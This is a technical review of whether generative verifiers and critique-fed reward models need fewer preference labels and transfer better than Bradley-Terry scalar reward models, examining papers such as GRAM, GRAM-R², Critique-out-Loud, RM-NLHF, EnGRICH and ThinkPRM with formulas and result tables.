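# Label efficiency and transfer to unseen prompts in generative verifiers and Bradley-Terry reward models

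## How do the two kinds of reward model turn preference labels into a score?

A reward model is a language model trained to score or rank answers by how well people would like them or by whether they are correct. It replaces a human judge where asking one would be too slow or expensive, especially in training chat assistants. One type, the scalar reward model, outputs a single number for each answer. The other, the generative verifier, outputs its verdict as text, often a single word such as Yes or No, and a program computes the score from that word's probability. Several papers since 2024 claim that generative verifiers, and scalar models that read a written critique before scoring, need fewer human judgements and perform better on prompts unlike those in their training data.

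A preference label is a judgement that one of two answers to a prompt is better. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RewardBench* that some projects also record ties or the strength of the preference, while others ask annotators to rank four or more answers at once. The reward model receives each comparison as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Labels are expensive, and Meta used about a million of them for its Llama 2 models, according to Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*. They are also noisy, and on some older test sets disagreement among annotators limits reward models' accuracy to 60 to 70%. Some labels come from language models instead of people. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) used a much larger language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, to choose the better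 answer in every training pair.

Reward models have two main uses. In Best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt and the reward model picks the one to keep, which requires only an ordering of the answers. In policy training, the reward model scores answers from the language model being trained, called the policy, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise those scores. The objective usually subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. This training requires a number for each answer, which some generative verifiers don't supply directly.

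### The Bradley-Terry score

To build a scalar reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a scalar head, a small layer with a single output. The model reads a prompt and one answer and returns a number *r*. Annotators compare answers but don't score them, so the model has to learn *r* from the comparisons.

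The standard method rests on a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the observed preferences are a noisy reflection of these strengths. If the strength of an answer is *e* to the power of its score, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

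$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The loss for one preference label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Suppose the model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the same scores would give a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.31 in the first case, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has very little effect on training.

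The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would produce the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt. Some versions of the loss also use the strength of the preference. Ye and colleagues subtract a margin from the score difference, and the margin is larger when the annotator thought the chosen answer was much better. With a margin of 0.5, the loss for scores of 1.2 and 0.4 would be 0.55 instead of 0.37, and the model would have to score the two answers further apart to reduce it.

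Some scalar models in this literature are not Bradley-Terry models. For mathematics problems, *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trains its scalar baseline on single solutions, each labelled correct or incorrect. The baseline's head outputs the probability that a solution is correct, and the loss (binary cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. If a generative verifier outperforms this baseline, the result is therefore evidence about scalar heads, and only indirectly about the Bradley-Terry loss.

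### Verdicts written as tokens

Generative verifiers keep the layer that predicts the next token. The simplest is the pointwise Yes/No verifier of Zhang and colleagues. Its input is a problem, one proposed solution and the question of whether the answer is correct. Training raises the probability of the token Yes after correct solutions and of No after incorrect ones. The score is the probability of Yes, so two solutions that would both get a Yes can still have different ranks. By default, Zhang and colleagues add a second term to the loss that trains the same model to write correct solutions. The loss for their scalar baseline has no equivalent term.

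A pairwise verifier reads both answers at once, with an instruction to reply A if the first is better and B if the second is. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) train such a model on ordinary preference labels. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the letter of the winning answer. This method doesn't assume that each answer has its own score, so it is easier to compare two answers than to score one.

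Both ways around the problem use a reference answer. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) have the language model write the reference, then run the comparison twice, with the new answer first and then second, because verifiers tend to favour one position regardless of which answer is in it. The score is the average of the two probabilities that the new answer wins. If it wins with probability 0.8 from first place and 0.6 from second, its score is 0.7. Mahan and colleagues instead point out that the Bradley-Terry formula can be inverted, so that the score difference equals the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of beating the reference. A probability of 0.69 gives the score difference of 0.8 from the earlier example. Wang and colleagues also derive a direct algebraic link between the losses of the two kinds of reward model.

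All of these are direct verifiers, which output the verdict without writing anything first. A reasoning verifier writes an assessment of the answer before giving its verdict, so the probability of Yes or A depends on that assessment. Because any one assessment may contain a mistake, developers often sample many and take a majority vote. In the pointwise version, this vote is actually an average. Zhang and colleagues sample 32 assessments of each solution and take the mean probability of Yes. In Mahan and colleagues' pairwise version, the share of votes can serve as the preference probability, so 24 out of 32 votes for answer A would give a probability of 0.75.

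An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the difference. A word problem prices two streaming services at 10 dollars each, with a 20% discount for taking both. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each" and charges 8 dollars for the bundle instead of 16. The scalar baseline gives this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier computes the bundle price, identifies the discrepancy and ends with No, and its averaged score is 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method, so it does not measure how often the two models differ in this way.

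A reasoning verifier learns from written assessments, which preference labels do not include. Mahan and colleagues have the model write its own assessments. They keep those whose verdict agrees with the label, train the model on them and repeat. In a variant, a model is given the correct verdict and writes a justification for it. For grade-school mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used a separate model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, to write the assessments. Filtering by the verdict alone worked poorly there because random guesses answer half of all Yes/No questions correctly, so assessments with bad reasoning can pass the filter. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave Gemini a reference solution when it wrote the assessments, and left that solution out of the verifier's training data.

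### Scalar models that read a critique

Papers often group critique-fed scalar models with the generative ones, although a scalar head produces their score. These models take the prompt, the answer and a written critique of the answer as input, and their training uses the Bradley-Terry loss described above.

In Ye and colleagues' version, a separate language model writes a short critique of each answer, and the reward model takes the answer followed by the critique as input. Only the reward model is trained, and it is not trained to generate text. The same critic is also needed at test time, because the reward model was trained on answers with critiques.

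Ankner and colleagues use a single reward model to write critiques and score responses, with one head for language and one for the score. The model first learns to imitate critiques by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. It then writes its own critiques for the whole training set, and these replace the Llama critiques because the scalar head receives only the model's own critiques once the model is in use. Finally, both heads train together on a weighted sum of the Bradley-Terry loss and a loss for predicting the critique. The final score can be an average over several sampled critiques, much like a majority vote.

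Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, train a reward model on its own critiques instead of a stronger teacher's. The model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a grade from 1 to 10, and they keep a training pair only if the chosen answer has the higher average grade. They therefore use the preference label both to train the scalar head and to filter the critiques. Training starts on critique writing alone and shifts towards the score in the last pass over the data.

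*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), classifies Ankner and colleagues' model as a generative reward model with scalar outputs. That is a defensible description of what the model produces, but it can mislead when comparing generative verifiers with Bradley-Terry reward models. Such a model is also trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, so if it outperforms a standard Bradley-Terry model, the result shows the value of written critiques rather than of a different loss.

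### Three ways to train a verifier

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to assign a higher probability to each token of a target text. The target is a one-token verdict for a direct verifier, and an assessment plus a verdict for a reasoning verifier.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of texts and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. When Mahan and colleagues apply it to a verifier, the pair consists of two assessments of the same comparison, one that reached the right verdict and one that did not, so the failed assessments, which SFT would discard, become training data too. (DPO was originally a method for training the policy without a separate reward model. The ratio between a policy's probabilities and those of its frozen copy can itself serve as a scalar score, and Lambert and colleagues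 tested many such models.)

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the verifier writes a group of assessments for the same question. Each assessment earns a reward if its verdict is correct, and training makes assessments with rewards above the group's average more likely. Liu and colleagues list several verifiers from 2025 that use GRPO, including DeepSeek-GRM and the Reward Reasoning Model.

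### Test sets and learning curves

A test is in-distribution if its questions come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different source. Mahan and colleagues train on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and test on a held-out part of UltraFeedback (in-distribution) and on RewardBench (out-of-distribution). Out-of-distribution questions can also be harder than the training questions, as when Zhang and colleagues train on grade-school math problems and test on competition math.

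RewardBench, the test set that Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, appears in most of these papers. It has 2,985 pairs in four parts.

| Part | Pairs | What the reward model has to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | The better answer to an open-ended prompt, usually with a clear gap in quality |
| Chat Hard | 456 | The answer that follows the instruction, over one that may look good but answers a different prompt |
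| Safety | 740 | A refusal where the request is dangerous or offensive, and a real answer where it only sounds dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code over code with a bug (984 pairs), and a correct mathematical solution over a faulty one (447 pairs) |

A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, and guessing gets half of them right. Within the Reasoning part, code and mathematics have equal weight despite their different sizes. The overall score is the average of the four parts, so one pair in Chat affects it about four times as much as one in Reasoning. The original benchmark also had a fifth part, drawn from older preference test sets and counted at half weight. Many later papers leave it out, so averages from different papers may not be comparable.

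It is unclear whether RewardBench is a good test of transfer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that models score about 20 points lower on this successor benchmark, which uses newly collected human prompts. Whether RewardBench is out-of-distribution also depends on a model's training data. Ankner and colleagues took half of their training prompts from UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, code and logic problems, so the Reasoning part of RewardBench is closer to their models' training data than to that of a model trained only on UltraFeedback.

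A claim about label efficiency requires a learning curve, which plots test accuracy against the number of training labels. The label-equivalence ratio is the number of labels the baseline needs to reach a given accuracy, divided by the number the new method needs. Ye and colleagues trained scalar models on 5,000 to 200,000 pairs. With critiques by Cohere's Command R+, 5,000 pairs did about as well as 90,000 pairs without critiques, a ratio of 18. That ratio applies only at that level of accuracy, and it is close to one at around 200,000 pairs, where the two curves meet. Where the baseline's curve is nearly flat, a small error in accuracy changes the ratio a great deal.

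### Four quantities under the name of efficiency

The ratio counts preference labels, which are the proper subject of the first claim. Papers also use the same word for savings on three other things.

A step-level label judges a single step of a solution. Process reward models, which score solutions step by step, learn from these labels. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that a generative process reward model trained on as few as 8,000 step-level labels outperformed scalar ones trained on orders of magnitude more. If each solution has ten steps, 8,000 labels cover only 800 solutions, so they aren't directly comparable to 8,000 preference labels. The comparison is even harder because software can also produce step-level labels, by completing a solution many times from a given step and counting how often the result is correct.

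The written critiques and assessments that a model learns from are a separate form of supervision. The 5,000 pairs in Ye and colleagues' experiment came with 10,000 critiques, which the ratio of 18 does not include. When another language model writes the critiques, they take computing time and pass on some of that model's knowledge. People can also write them, but this takes an annotator much more work per pair than marking the better answer. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques to improve generative reward models, and splits a model's critique into single claims that can be matched by meaning.

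| Work | Labels used in training | Author of the rationales | Assessments per test item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 5,000 to 200,000 preference pairs | A separate language model | One per answer |
| Ankner and colleagues | Preference pairs labelled by a larger model | The same larger model, then the reward model itself | One per answer, or several averaged |
| Yu and colleagues | Human and synthetic preference pairs | The reward model's own base model | One per answer, or several averaged |
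| Zhang and colleagues | Solutions marked correct or incorrect | Gemini 1.0 Pro, for grade-school mathematics | 32 per solution |
| Mahan and colleagues | About 61,000 preference pairs (UltraFeedback) | The verifier itself or a stronger model | 32 per pair |
| Wang and colleagues | 400,000 preference pairs | None | None, only the verdict token |

Finally, a more accurate reward model can reach the same Best-of-N success rate with fewer candidate answers sampled at test time. This reduces sampling however much training the model required, but assessing the candidates can take a lot of computation. With 32 candidates and 32 assessments of each, the reasoning verifier of Zhang and colleagues generates 1,024 texts for one problem, whereas a scalar model processes each of the 32 candidates once and generates no text.

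## Do written critiques reduce the number of preference labels needed?

Ye and colleagues estimate that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. They started with 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers to open-ended requests. One annotator compared each pair and rated the difference, and 87% of the ratings were "slightly better", the lowest of three grades. Six language models then each wrote a one-paragraph critique of every answer's helpfulness and correctness. The smallest model was LLaMA2-7B-Chat, and the strongest was GPT-4 Turbo.

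For each critic, Ye and colleagues trained scalar reward models from three starting checkpoints. LLaMA2-7B Base and Command-35B Base are plain pretrained models. Command R is a version of the Command base model that its developer, Cohere, had already tuned on instructions and a large amount of preference data. The baseline used the same pairs and the same loss but no critiques. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over the four parts of RewardBench.

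| Critic | From LLaMA2-7B Base | From Command-35B Base | From Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Command R | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raise accuracy by 8 points on the smaller base model and 11.5 on the larger one. Ye and colleagues state gains of 16 and 14 points in their text, but their scores on the four parts don't average to those figures. Critiques from weaker models help much less, and those from LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered the smaller model's accuracy.

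Critiques from five of the six critics lowered Command R's average score, and GPT-4 Turbo's raised it by only one point. On PandaLM, a second test set with labels from three people per pair, the model without critiques got 63% right and the best model with critiques got 55%. Ye and colleagues suspect that Command R's earlier training had already taught it most of what the critiques could add. Command R without critiques also did slightly better than Command-35B Base with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. A developer who starts from a preference-tuned model therefore has little to gain from critiques, although the count of 5,000 labels excludes those used in that model's earlier training.

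### How stable is the ratio?

Ye and colleagues estimated how many preference labels the critiques saved. They trained models from the Command base without critiques on 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs, then looked for the number of pairs at which training without critiques matched the accuracy of training on 5,000 pairs with critiques.

| Critic for the 5,000 pairs | Plain pairs needed for the same accuracy | Label-equivalence ratio |
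|---|---|---|
| Command R or LLaMA2-70B-Chat | About 62,000 | 12 |
| Command R+ | About 90,000 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | More than 200,000 | Over 40 |

No training set had 62,000 or 90,000 pairs, so those two values were presumably interpolated between 50,000 and 100,000. The figure of 40 is 200,000 divided by 5,000. It is per pair, and each pair comes with two critiques, so one critique replaces at most about 20 labels. The advantage also shrinks with more data, and the curves with and without Command R+'s critiques meet at around 200,000 pairs.

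The Chat results on RewardBench make it hard to trust the reported points where the curves with and without critiques meet. After 5,000 pairs, the model without critiques gets only 25% of Chat pairs right, half of what guessing would get, and GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raise this to only 38%. With more data the score jumps to 91%. Ye and colleagues place the jump at 10,000 pairs, but they list no training set of that size. They also say that the curves for Reasoning meet at 20,000 pairs, whereas the overall curves meet near 200,000. The 10,000 and 20,000 are probably typos for 100,000 and 200,000.

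Chat makes up a quarter of the average, so a rise from 25% to 91% adds 16.5 points, more than any critic did. If the plain model's Chat score rose that much at 10,000 pairs and its other scores held steady, it would average 73%. That is higher than any of the critiqued models trained from the same base on 5,000 pairs, so the ratio would be at most 2. If the rise came at 100,000 pairs, Chat probably accounts for most of the plain model's improvement between 50,000 and 100,000. The ratios of 12 and 18 would then mainly measure how much data a plain model needs before it stops ranking easy chat pairs backwards.

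The ratio of 40 also requires the plain model's accuracy outside Chat to have fallen as it trained on more pairs. A model with 91% on Chat can average less than 68% overall only if it averages about 60% or less on the other three parts, and the plain model already had 67% on those after 5,000 pairs. This may have happened, because accuracy on Chat Hard fell as the training set grew, and fell less with critiques. If so, the extra labels made the plain model worse on harder questions, and the ratio of 40 depends as much on this particular preference data as on the value of critiques.

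The low Chat score makes the ratio unstable. It doesn't simply inflate it, because the critiqued models also score low on Chat, which lowers the accuracy that the plain model has to match. The improvement from critiques at 5,000 pairs is more reliable, since it remains when Chat is left out. On the other three parts, Command R+'s critiques raise the average from 67% to 72%, and GPT-4 Turbo's raise it to 78%.

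### Knowledge from the critic

A larger problem with the label count is that the critiques draw on knowledge that the labels don't contain. The 5,000 labeled pairs were open-ended conversations, yet one of the largest gains from critiques was on Reasoning, which consists of code and mathematics. With Command-35B Base as the starting model, critiques from Command R+ raised accuracy there from 72% to 81%, and critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised it to 85%. The reward model also receives a critique of every test answer before scoring it, which the plain model doesn't.

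Ye and colleagues tried to rule out that critiques just pass on the critic's own judgement. They asked Command R+ to grade each test answer from 0 to 10 and counted a pair as correct if the preferred answer had the higher grade. Command R+ got 7% on Reasoning and 28% on Chat Hard, far below the reward models given its critiques. When it wrote a critique before grading, its Reasoning score rose to 37%.

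Command R+'s score of 7% on a two-way choice is a weak control because it mostly reflects ties, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Command R+ often gave both answers the same grade, and a tie counted as an error. Asking it directly which answer was better would have been a fairer test of its knowledge. A better test of label efficiency would have been to have Command R+ label additional pairs and train a model without critiques on them. If that model had matched the one trained with critiques, the benefit would have come from the critic's knowledge rather than the written form of the critique.

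### Models that write their own critiques

The Critique-out-Loud models of Ankner and colleagues write their own critiques before scoring an answer, so they need no outside critic at test time. Ankner and colleagues compared them with standard scalar models trained on the same preference pairs from the same base models. On RewardBench, the Critique-out-Loud models scored 4.65 percentage points higher at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points higher at 70 billion. They also picked better answers in Best-of-N selection on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts.

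These gains were measured at a fixed number of labels. Without the baseline's learning curve, we can't tell how many times more labels the baseline would need to match them. It's also unclear how much saving labels would matter here, since a larger model supplied them and more would have required only more computation.

Yu and colleagues' method, Critic-RM, trains a reward model on critiques written by its own base model, so it comes closer to testing whether critiques help without adding knowledge from another model. They report accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and prompted language-model judges, and describe the method as data-efficient. That range covers both kinds of baseline, so it doesn't show the gain over a Bradley-Terry model alone.

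Self-written critiques could plausibly reduce the number of labels needed. When a pretrained model writes about an answer, it may recognise a bug or a missed instruction that a scalar head trained on a few thousand comparisons has not learned to detect. The model then needs preference labels only to learn which of its observations matter. If this explanation is right, critiques should help most when labels are few and the base model is already a competent critic.

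### Critiques written by people

People can also write the critiques. In an early trial with a small number of them, Ye and colleagues found that the human critiques worked slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's. Two groups have since used human critiques to train reasoning verifiers, which write their own assessments at test time.

Zhang and colleagues found that filtering by verdict alone has a weakness, because a verifier can give the right verdict for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind GRAM) starts from this weakness and measures how often it occurs on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset whose annotators also explained their choices. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique failed to match the human explanation 26% of the time. For RM-R1, a reasoning verifier with 7 billion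 parameters, this happened 44% of the time. Correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare on mathematics problems, where a guess seldom succeeds.

A verifier can have a good reason that the annotator didn't mention, so a mismatch isn't always an error. Wang and colleagues checked the method on 49 critiques they had judged by hand. GPT-5-mini agreed with their judgement on 42 when it compared each critique's main arguments with those of the human critique, but on only 24 when it wasn't given the human critique.

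RM-NLHF adds a comparison with human critiques to GRPO. An assessment gets a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if its main arguments also match the human critique. Most preference data has no human critiques, so a second model, MetaRM, learns from the critiqued pairs to predict the reward on the rest. MetaRM keeps training alongside the verifier, whose critiques change over time. The full training set had 164,062 preference pairs, of which 36,255 had human critiques.

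Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter verifier averaged 61.6% on seven test sets when they removed the bonus and kept everything else the same. They report 64.8% with the bonus, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. Scalar models of about this size, trained on other data, still score higher on these tests. In a smaller experiment, they hid half of the HelpSteer3 critiques and used MetaRM for the rest, and the verifier did about as well as it did with all the critiques. MetaRM therefore reduced the number of human critiques needed, but the number of preference labels stayed the same. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed, without MetaRM for the rest, was worse than using no critiques.

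*EnGRICH*, published in October 2026, uses 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques. A large language model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns each human critique into a short list of points that a good assessment should cover. One small model learns to write such lists for new pairs, and another checks whether an assessment covers each point correctly, leaves it out or gets it wrong. With *m* points matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect, the quality score is

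$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

An assessment that matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. If its verdict is right, its reward is 1 plus half that score, or 1.29. The reward is zero if the verdict is wrong, even when the reasons are good.

This design can get more training signal from each preference label. If all eight assessments in a GRPO group reach the wrong verdict, their rewards are identical and the verifier learns nothing from the label. *EnGRICH* then has the verifier revise one assessment using the list of points, without showing it the label, and puts the revision in the group if its verdict is right. If all eight are right, the quality score still separates good reasons from bad ones.

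The experiments compare several training methods on two base models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B. RC-GRPO is an earlier method that rewards agreement with the reasons in a human critique, and it can train only on critiqued pairs. The last two columns give average accuracy on seven test sets, in per cent.

| Method | Preference labels | Human critiques | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
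| Imitation of human critiques (SFT) | 12,000 | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| GRPO on labels alone | 60,000 | 0 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 12,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| *EnGRICH* | 60,000 | 12,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

With the same labels, *EnGRICH* gains about 3 points over GRPO on both base models. RM-NLHF gains almost nothing here, compared with 1.9 points in Wang and colleagues' own test, which used different base models and a different amount of data. Imitating human critiques directly made Qwen3-4B slightly worse than before training.

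The comparison between RC-GRPO and GRPO bears most directly on label efficiency. On Qwen3-4B, RC-GRPO with 12,000 labels and critiques did as well as GRPO with 60,000 labels and no critiques. On Gemma3-12B, it scored 0.8 points lower. But GRPO was not trained on the same 12,000 pairs alone, so the critiques may not explain these results. Those pairs may be more useful than the other 48,000, which come from many different sources, or accuracy may level off well before 60,000 labels.

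Most of the gain also depends on using the preference labels to refine what the model learned from human critiques. In one variant, the model that writes the lists of points was trained on the 12,000 human critiques and then frozen. Accuracy fell to 66.2% on Qwen3-4B, barely above GRPO without critiques, and to 66.7% on Gemma3-12B, slightly below that baseline. The full method keeps training the list-writing model, and for 48,000 of the pairs, the preference label is the only human signal it receives.

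*EnGRICH* also varies the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000, and accuracy rises with it. Every run uses all 60,000 labels, so the experiment measures what critiques add to a given set of labels, not how many labels they can replace. Accuracy per hour of annotation also depends on how long a critique takes to write. If writing one takes as long as judging five pairs, 12,000 critiques take as long as 60,000 more labels, which would double the training set. Neither group trained a verifier on that larger set for comparison.

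## Do next-token verifiers reach the same accuracy with fewer labels?

Generative verifiers can reach high accuracy with few labels, but most of the reported savings come from unlabelled data, written reasoning and capable base models. To isolate the effect of the verdict token, one would need learning curves for a scalar model and a generative verifier that share a base model and a set of labels. Such pairs of curves are very rare. Wang and colleagues come closest in their work on GRAM, where they trained both kinds on the same 40,000 and 400,000 pairs. The scalar model did better on test data from the same source, so the verdict token alone didn't save labels there. (The 6.4-fold saving that Zhang and colleagues report for their generative verifiers is in candidate solutions sampled at test time, not in labels.)

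### Unlabelled pairs before labelled ones

GRAM is a direct verifier that trains in two stages. In the first stage, the model reads a prompt and learns to write two different answers to it, one after the other, without being told which is better. For a prompt *x* and answers *a* and *b*, the loss is

$$-\log P(a, b \mid x) = -\log P(a \mid x) - \log P(b \mid x, a)$$

The last term makes the model predict the second answer after reading the first. Wang and colleagues argue that this teaches the model how answers to the same prompt differ, which it must know to compare them. In the second stage, the model reads labelled pairs and learns to output A or B. Both stages use the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference data, with the labels hidden in the first stage. The base models are LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct.

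The second stage also uses label smoothing, which trains the model to give the preferred answer a probability of 90% instead of 100%. If *d* is the difference between the model's raw outputs for the right and the wrong letter, the loss becomes

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} + 0.1\,d$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with *d* in place of the difference between two scores. The second term penalises overconfidence. The total loss is lowest at *d* = 2.2, where the probability is 90%, and rises beyond that.

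Wang and colleagues then adapted GRAM to two tasks, judging summaries and judging harmlessness, using 1,000 to 10,000 labels for each. With 3,000 summarization labels, GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000. They also fine-tuned their scalar and generative baselines on the task labels and report that GRAM was more accurate than both, though they show this only in plots without listed values.

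GRAM used 31 times fewer summarization labels and its accuracy was 2.2 points lower, but it had already trained on 400,000 general preference labels. Some of those general labels probably concerned summaries, because Wang and colleagues had to filter summarization out of the general data for a later experiment. The result therefore doesn't show that GRAM needs fewer labels in total, but it is useful to a developer who can download a general reward model and has few labels for a new task.

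That later experiment is cleaner, because the models go straight from unlabelled pairs to 5,000 summarization labels.

| Unlabelled pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| 100,000 general pairs, summarization removed | 67.4 |
| 100,000 general pairs, some of them summaries | 71.6 |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7 |

Unlabelled pairs raise accuracy by 11 to 18 points here. Even pairs from other tasks help a lot, although the baseline without them is weak, only 6.5 points better than guessing.

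This is good evidence that the first stage helps, but not that generative verifiers are better than scalar models. A developer could run the first stage, then replace the output layer with a scalar head and train on the Bradley-Terry loss. GRAM's ablations remove parts of the two stages but don't include this combination. Scalar models can also use unlabelled data, and *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) lists two that do, POLAR and Skywork-Reward-V2.

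### Self-training with written reasons

GRAM-R², by much of the same group, extends the idea to a reasoning verifier. It first trains a helper model, based on Qwen3-14B, to explain a preference when given the label, using the 40,500 preference pairs in HelpSteer3 and the annotators' reasons for them. The helper then writes explanations for a million labelled pairs that have none, and the verifier learns to write an explanation followed by a verdict.

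For each pair, the helper writes four explanations and a program keeps the most specific one. The score is

$$-\frac{\log P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{pair, label})}{\log P(\text{explanation})}$$

and the highest score wins. Suppose two explanations both have a log-probability of −60 when the helper sees the pair and the label. Without that context, one falls to −120 and the other, a stock phrase that would fit almost any pair, only to −70. Their scores are −0.5 and −0.86, so the program keeps the first.

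The verifier then goes through three rounds of self-training. In each round, it judges 750,000 unlabelled pairs, a filter keeps the 500,000 most confident verdicts in the right format, and the helper writes explanations for them. The verifier then retrains on the enlarged set. The three rounds add 1.5 million unlabelled pairs in total, after which the verifier is trained on HelpSteer3.

The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice subtle differences between answers. All the models start from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct.

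| Model | Labelled pairs without reasons | Unlabelled pairs | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 1,000,000 | 0 | 76.0 |
| Direct verifier | 1,000,000 | 0 | 79.2 |
| Reasoning verifier, explanations by the helper | 100,000 | 0 | 74.3 |
| GRAM-R² without written reasons | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 80.4 |
| GRAM-R² without the million labelled pairs | 0 | 1,500,000 | 82.6 |
| GRAM-R² | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 85.7 |

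With the same million labels, the direct verifier beats the scalar model by 3.2 points. This comparison uses only one training-set size, so it doesn't show how many fewer labels the verifier would need to match the scalar model. Adding 1.5 million self-labelled pairs without reasons gains another 1.2 points, and the full method gains 6.5, so most of the improvement depends on the written reasons. Wang and colleagues also found that the direct verifier, despite its good benchmark score, did much worse in Best-of-N selection and in adapting to new tasks, which they attribute to overfitting to the labelled data.

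The version trained without the million labelled pairs is the most interesting for label efficiency. It beats the scalar model by 6.6 points, and its description mentions no human supervision other than HelpSteer3. Taken at face value, this means it used at least 25 times fewer labels than the scalar model. However, it's unclear which model supplied this version's verdicts on the unlabelled pairs. If they came from the main self-training run, the verifier that produced them had already learned from the million labels.

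Accuracy also depends heavily on which helper model writes the explanations. On the same 100,000 preference-labeled pairs, it ranged from 64.7% with GPT-4o, which was only prompted, to 74.8% with a trained Qwen3-32B. This 10-point difference is larger than the gap between the scalar model and full GRAM-R².

With the standard helper, the verifier trained on 100,000 labels comes within 2 points of the scalar model trained on a million. This is probably not reliable evidence of a nearly tenfold saving, because scalar models seem to gain slowly from extra labels on this test. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model of the same size trained on 77,000 pairs, scores 70.1%, only 6 points below the model trained on thirteen times as many labels.

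Wang and colleagues also adapted GRAM-R² to science and code with small samples of labels. With 1,000 science labels, it was 17.1 points more accurate than a generative verifier trained on those labels alone. The comparison included no scalar models. The labels came from HelpSteer3, the dataset used to train the helper to explain preferences, so GRAM-R² had indirectly learned from HelpSteer3 before it was trained on the 1,000 labels.

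### One per cent of the step labels

*Process Reward Models That Think* claims the largest saving in labels and has the best learning curve. Its reasoning verifier, ThinkPRM, checks a mathematical solution step by step. It learned from about 8,000 step-level labels, roughly 1% of the 712,000 in PRM800K, a dataset of solutions whose steps people marked as right or wrong.

The researchers used the human labels only to filter training data. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote assessments of PRM800K solutions, and the researchers kept 1,000 in which every step's verdict matched the human label. They then trained ThinkPRM to imitate these assessments, which average 1,037 tokens. The training set therefore contains about a million tokens of synthetic reasoning, or about 130 for each of the 8,000 labels. That count excludes labels used to reject assessments, so the real number is somewhat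 higher.

In a larger run, training on 65,000 assessments that were right about every step produced a better verifier than training on 128,000 that were right about the solution as a whole, even though labels for the whole solution are cheaper.

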